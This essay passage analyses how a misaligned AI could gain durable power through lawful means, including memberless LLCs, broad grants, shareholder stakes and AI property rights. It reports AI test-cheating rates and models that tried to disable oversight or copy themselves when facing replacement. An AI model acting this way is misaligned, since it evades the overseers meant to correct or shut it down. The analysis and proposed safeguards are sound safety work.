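| Acquire a broad grant | Obtain a contract that lets it decide what its task requires | Rudd's concession let his party do whatever they thought necessary to get the minerals. |
| Obtain recognition | Get a registry, regulator or court to accept the contract or company as valid | The United States recognised the flag of Leopold's association. |
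| Give others a stake | Take on lenders, shareholders, staff and customers | The charter of 1889 gave investors a reason to defend Lobengula's grant. |
| Resist reversal | Argue that undoing the arrangement would hurt people who relied on it | The Privy Council held in 1918 that African land rights would have been inconsistent with white settlement. |

None of these steps has to be secret or illegal. Together they require a system that pursues the same aim for months or years, and people who keep honouring documents whose results they dislike. African rulers could not repeal the charters that companies used against them, but a legislature today could dissolve a company or cancel its licence. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many voters, lenders and public services would suffer if the legislature did so.

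### Companies without people

In the United States, software cannot be anyone's legal agent, because both the principal and the agent must be persons (Powell, *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*). But a company is a legal person, and *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how software could run one that has no human members. The method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business whose members govern it through a private operating agreement.

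A founder sets up an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a program decides. The founder then transfers the program and its computers to the company and resigns. Nobody inside the company can now overrule the program, even though it has gained no rights of its own. The company owns the bank account and signs the leases.

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic among lawyers, replies that courts would not let an LLC continue once its last member had left. He thinks judges would see this as an abuse of the statutes' purpose, even if the wording of some statutes allows it. Bayern answers that the founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then resign from both. Alternatively, the operating agreement could require so many approvals for any change that the LLC's human members could never in practice make one. One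 permissive state would be enough, because other states generally leave a company's internal government to the law of the state where it was formed.

Scherer may be right about the company with no members, but Bayern's alternatives make the point less important. As Bayern wrote for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), it takes "only one cooperating human being" to authorise software that works on its own. A director who approved whatever an AI system recommended would give the system much the same powers without needing a new legal arrangement. The company would still have to obey regulators and answer lawsuits, and the state could try to dissolve it.

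LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that programs could control companies and finds the prospect alarming. He expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. A corporate identity would also let a program trade and grow rich without revealing that it was a program. This last risk matters most for a misaligned system that stays within the law, because its trading partners would have no reason to check who controls the company.

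### American law in 2026

Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood, largely because legislators worry that companies will shift blame to their software. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026. Its act excludes AI, algorithms, software and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to the summary on FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but it died in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations* (2026).

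The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. The ban also covers bodies of water, plants and the weather. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has asked a court to strike the law down as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026.

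Neither Utah's law nor Tennessee's clearly prevents Bayern's technique. If a Utah court enforced the company's contracts, it would be recognising an LLC, which is already a legal person, and could say that it had not recognised the program as one.

A bill in Ohio, still pending in June 2026, comes much closer. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void the appointment of an AI system as a company's officer, director or manager. It would also bar AI systems from "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, and would attribute any assets an AI system generates to the person responsible for the system. The bill has been mocked for banning marriage to chatbots, but its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told reporters that he mainly wanted to keep AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *AI in high schools, in identity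 theft and in porn*. The bill would still allow a human director to sign whatever an AI system proposed.

The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws expires or provides for review as the science of AI changes, and suggests requiring legislators to renew them after ten years. Permanence is a smaller fault than the gaps in these laws, because a legislature can repeal a ban more easily than it can take property from a company with shareholders.

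Some lawyers want to use company law to keep AI systems accountable. Arbel (2026) proposes an "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. The company would own the computing power its AI systems needed, so those systems would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Courts could then treat the company as a single actor and fine it. Brensing (2026) is developing a pilot that uses limited companies in the European Union and stresses that the arrangement must be reversible.

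### The case for giving AI systems rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) go further and argue that AI systems themselves should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Their reason is human safety, and the argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. They begin with a capable, misaligned system that the law treats as its developer's property. The developer wants to shut it down or retrain it, and the system wants to prevent this. In their model, each side can either leave the other alone or attack it, and shutting the system down counts as an attack.

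| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking gets each side 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 in peace. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

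A right not to be deleted would be an unreliable remedy. It transfers value from people to the AI, so the AI has reason to doubt that people would honor it. It also works only for some payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

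Trade creates new value instead. An enforceable bargain, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time, might be worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 such bargains, each side would have 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Courts can enforce thousands of these small bargains, but a contract not to attack would be useless because no court would survive an attack to enforce it.

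Salib and Goldstein don't account for the parties valuing later gains less, and say that doing so would generally just require more bargains. That is true only if the parties are patient enough. If δ is the value of a gain one bargain later relative to the same gain now, as in Thompson's model, an endless series of bargains is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At a thousand bargains a year, an AI would need to value next year's gains at about 55 per cent of this year's. At ten a year, the figure rises to more than 99 per cent. The peace therefore depends on a large volume of trade, which requires people to keep having something to sell.

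Mutual attack is also a stable result in the model, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting AI systems rights before the systems are dangerous, to show that people mean to cooperate.

### Whether the rights are themselves the route

An AI with property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence, and grow under the law's protection until it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously, but argue that rights make little difference to a weak system, which people can control anyway, or to an overwhelmingly strong one, which has nothing to gain from trade. Rights matter for systems in between. In their model, these systems would attack at once if they had no rights, so rights would at worst delay the conflict.

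The delay could still make things worse if the AI used it to become overwhelmingly strong. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. They would bar an AI from spending money on weapons or political influence and from improving its own abilities without human oversight, and they might require it to report how it used its computing power. Courts would set penalties by how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had harmed no one yet, and an AI that owned property would have something to lose.

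They also consider whether the rights, once granted, might be impossible to take back. They expect that people would unite to withdraw them if AI systems did something frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a sudden attack, but a poor one to the fear that AI systems would accumulate power gradually and lawfully, because there might never be such an event.

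The model also treats humanity as a single player. In Lobengula's case, the company's shareholders and the ministers who had approved its charter were on the opposite side from him. People who worked for a rich AI or had lent it money would likewise have reasons to oppose taking its property away. If developers could control a misaligned system by monitoring it, conflict would not be certain even if the system had no rights, so granting it rights could create a danger without removing an existing one. The proposed duties are the most useful part of the plan, and legislators could impose many of them on human-owned companies.

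### AI systems that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes training AI agents to obey the law for its own sake, whereas Salib and Goldstein rely on outside incentives, such as the loss of money. A system with an internal motive to obey would follow the law even when nobody could catch it breaking it. But developers would have to instil that motive reliably, which is part of the problem of preventing misalignment.

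Such training would do much less to prevent conduct that is legal but harmful. A law-following negotiator in Rudd's place could not have promised to bring only ten men while planning to bring hundreds, because that would have been fraud. But it could have kept quiet about how many men a gold mine needs, since English law does not generally require one party to a bargain to explain the consequences to the other. It could also have set up its company wherever the rules were weakest and lobbied to weaken them further.

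Legislators could narrow the gap by giving AI agents stricter duties than ordinary negotiators have, including a duty to disclose foreseeable consequences. Developers could also train agents to respect a law's purpose as well as its wording, though people often disagree about that purpose.

### Meeting the letter of a task

AI systems have long found ways to satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. Salib and Goldstein describe an early example in which researchers rewarded a system in a boat-racing game for hitting objects along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same objects repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

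Current models still cheat on tasks, at very different rates. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Since two of the most capable models had low rates, cheating does not simply grow with ability. But even at the lowest of these rates, an agent would cheat about eight times in a thousand similar tasks.

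Cheating on a test is a shortcut within one task, far from the strategic use of law. To follow the four steps, an agent would have to want power for some later purpose, choose legal forms that served that purpose, and win over lenders and officials who had their own lawyers. In some older experiments, models that learned of plans to replace them acted more strategically, trying to disable oversight or copy themselves to other servers. They were trying to evade control, but did not seek legal rights that others would defend.

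### Safeguards from contract law

Courts can already protect people from documents written by a better-informed party, for example by reading ambiguous terms against the drafter. This would do little about Rudd's clause, which was very broad but clear, and a capable AI could easily avoid ambiguity. A stricter rule would limit an AI system to the powers listed in the contract, much as Lobengula's earlier concession to Joseph Wood had limited the miners.

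American courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, usually one with grossly unfair terms that the stronger side obtained by an unfair process. The Ngombi treaty, which exchanged two countries' sovereignty for a monthly payment of cloth, would be a good candidate. But courts judge each contract separately, by whether it was fair when signed. If an AI built up its position through hundreds of fair bargains, courts would have no unfair contract to strike down, so competition authorities or financial regulators would have to monitor its overall position.

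Cooling-off periods are usually short. Consumers in the European Union have fourteen days to withdraw from most online purchases, but Lobengula took about eleven weeks to hear from newspaper reports what his concession might allow. For a large delegation of power to an AI system, a small-scale trial would be more useful, because the effects would appear before the full grant began.

Requiring independent advice makes the stronger party responsible for arranging it. In England, a bank that accepts a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts must take steps to ensure that she understands it, normally through a solicitor, or risk being unable to enforce it. A similar rule could make an AI system's contract unenforceable unless the other side had received advice from someone with no stake in it. Under that rule, Rudd would have had to find Lobengula a neutral adviser.

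The strongest protection is a grant that the giver can take back. Most American states let children cancel their contracts, and Salib and Goldstein use this to argue that AI systems should not have contract rights until they can use them well. Adults might need the same protection when dealing with a much more capable AI. But a right to cancel often ends once an innocent third party has paid for the property, even if the original buyer obtained it by fraud. A reversible grant would therefore have to forbid resale and borrowing against it, and lapse unless the giver renewed it. The holders of the Rudd Concession, by contrast, could sell it on freely.

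Whoever grants authority to an AI must also be able to manage without it. If a city let an AI system run its electricity network and dismissed the engineers, it could legally cancel the contract but would have nobody to keep the power on. To be able to cancel in practice, the city would need to keep enough staff and equipment to take over, and practise doing so while the contract was in force.
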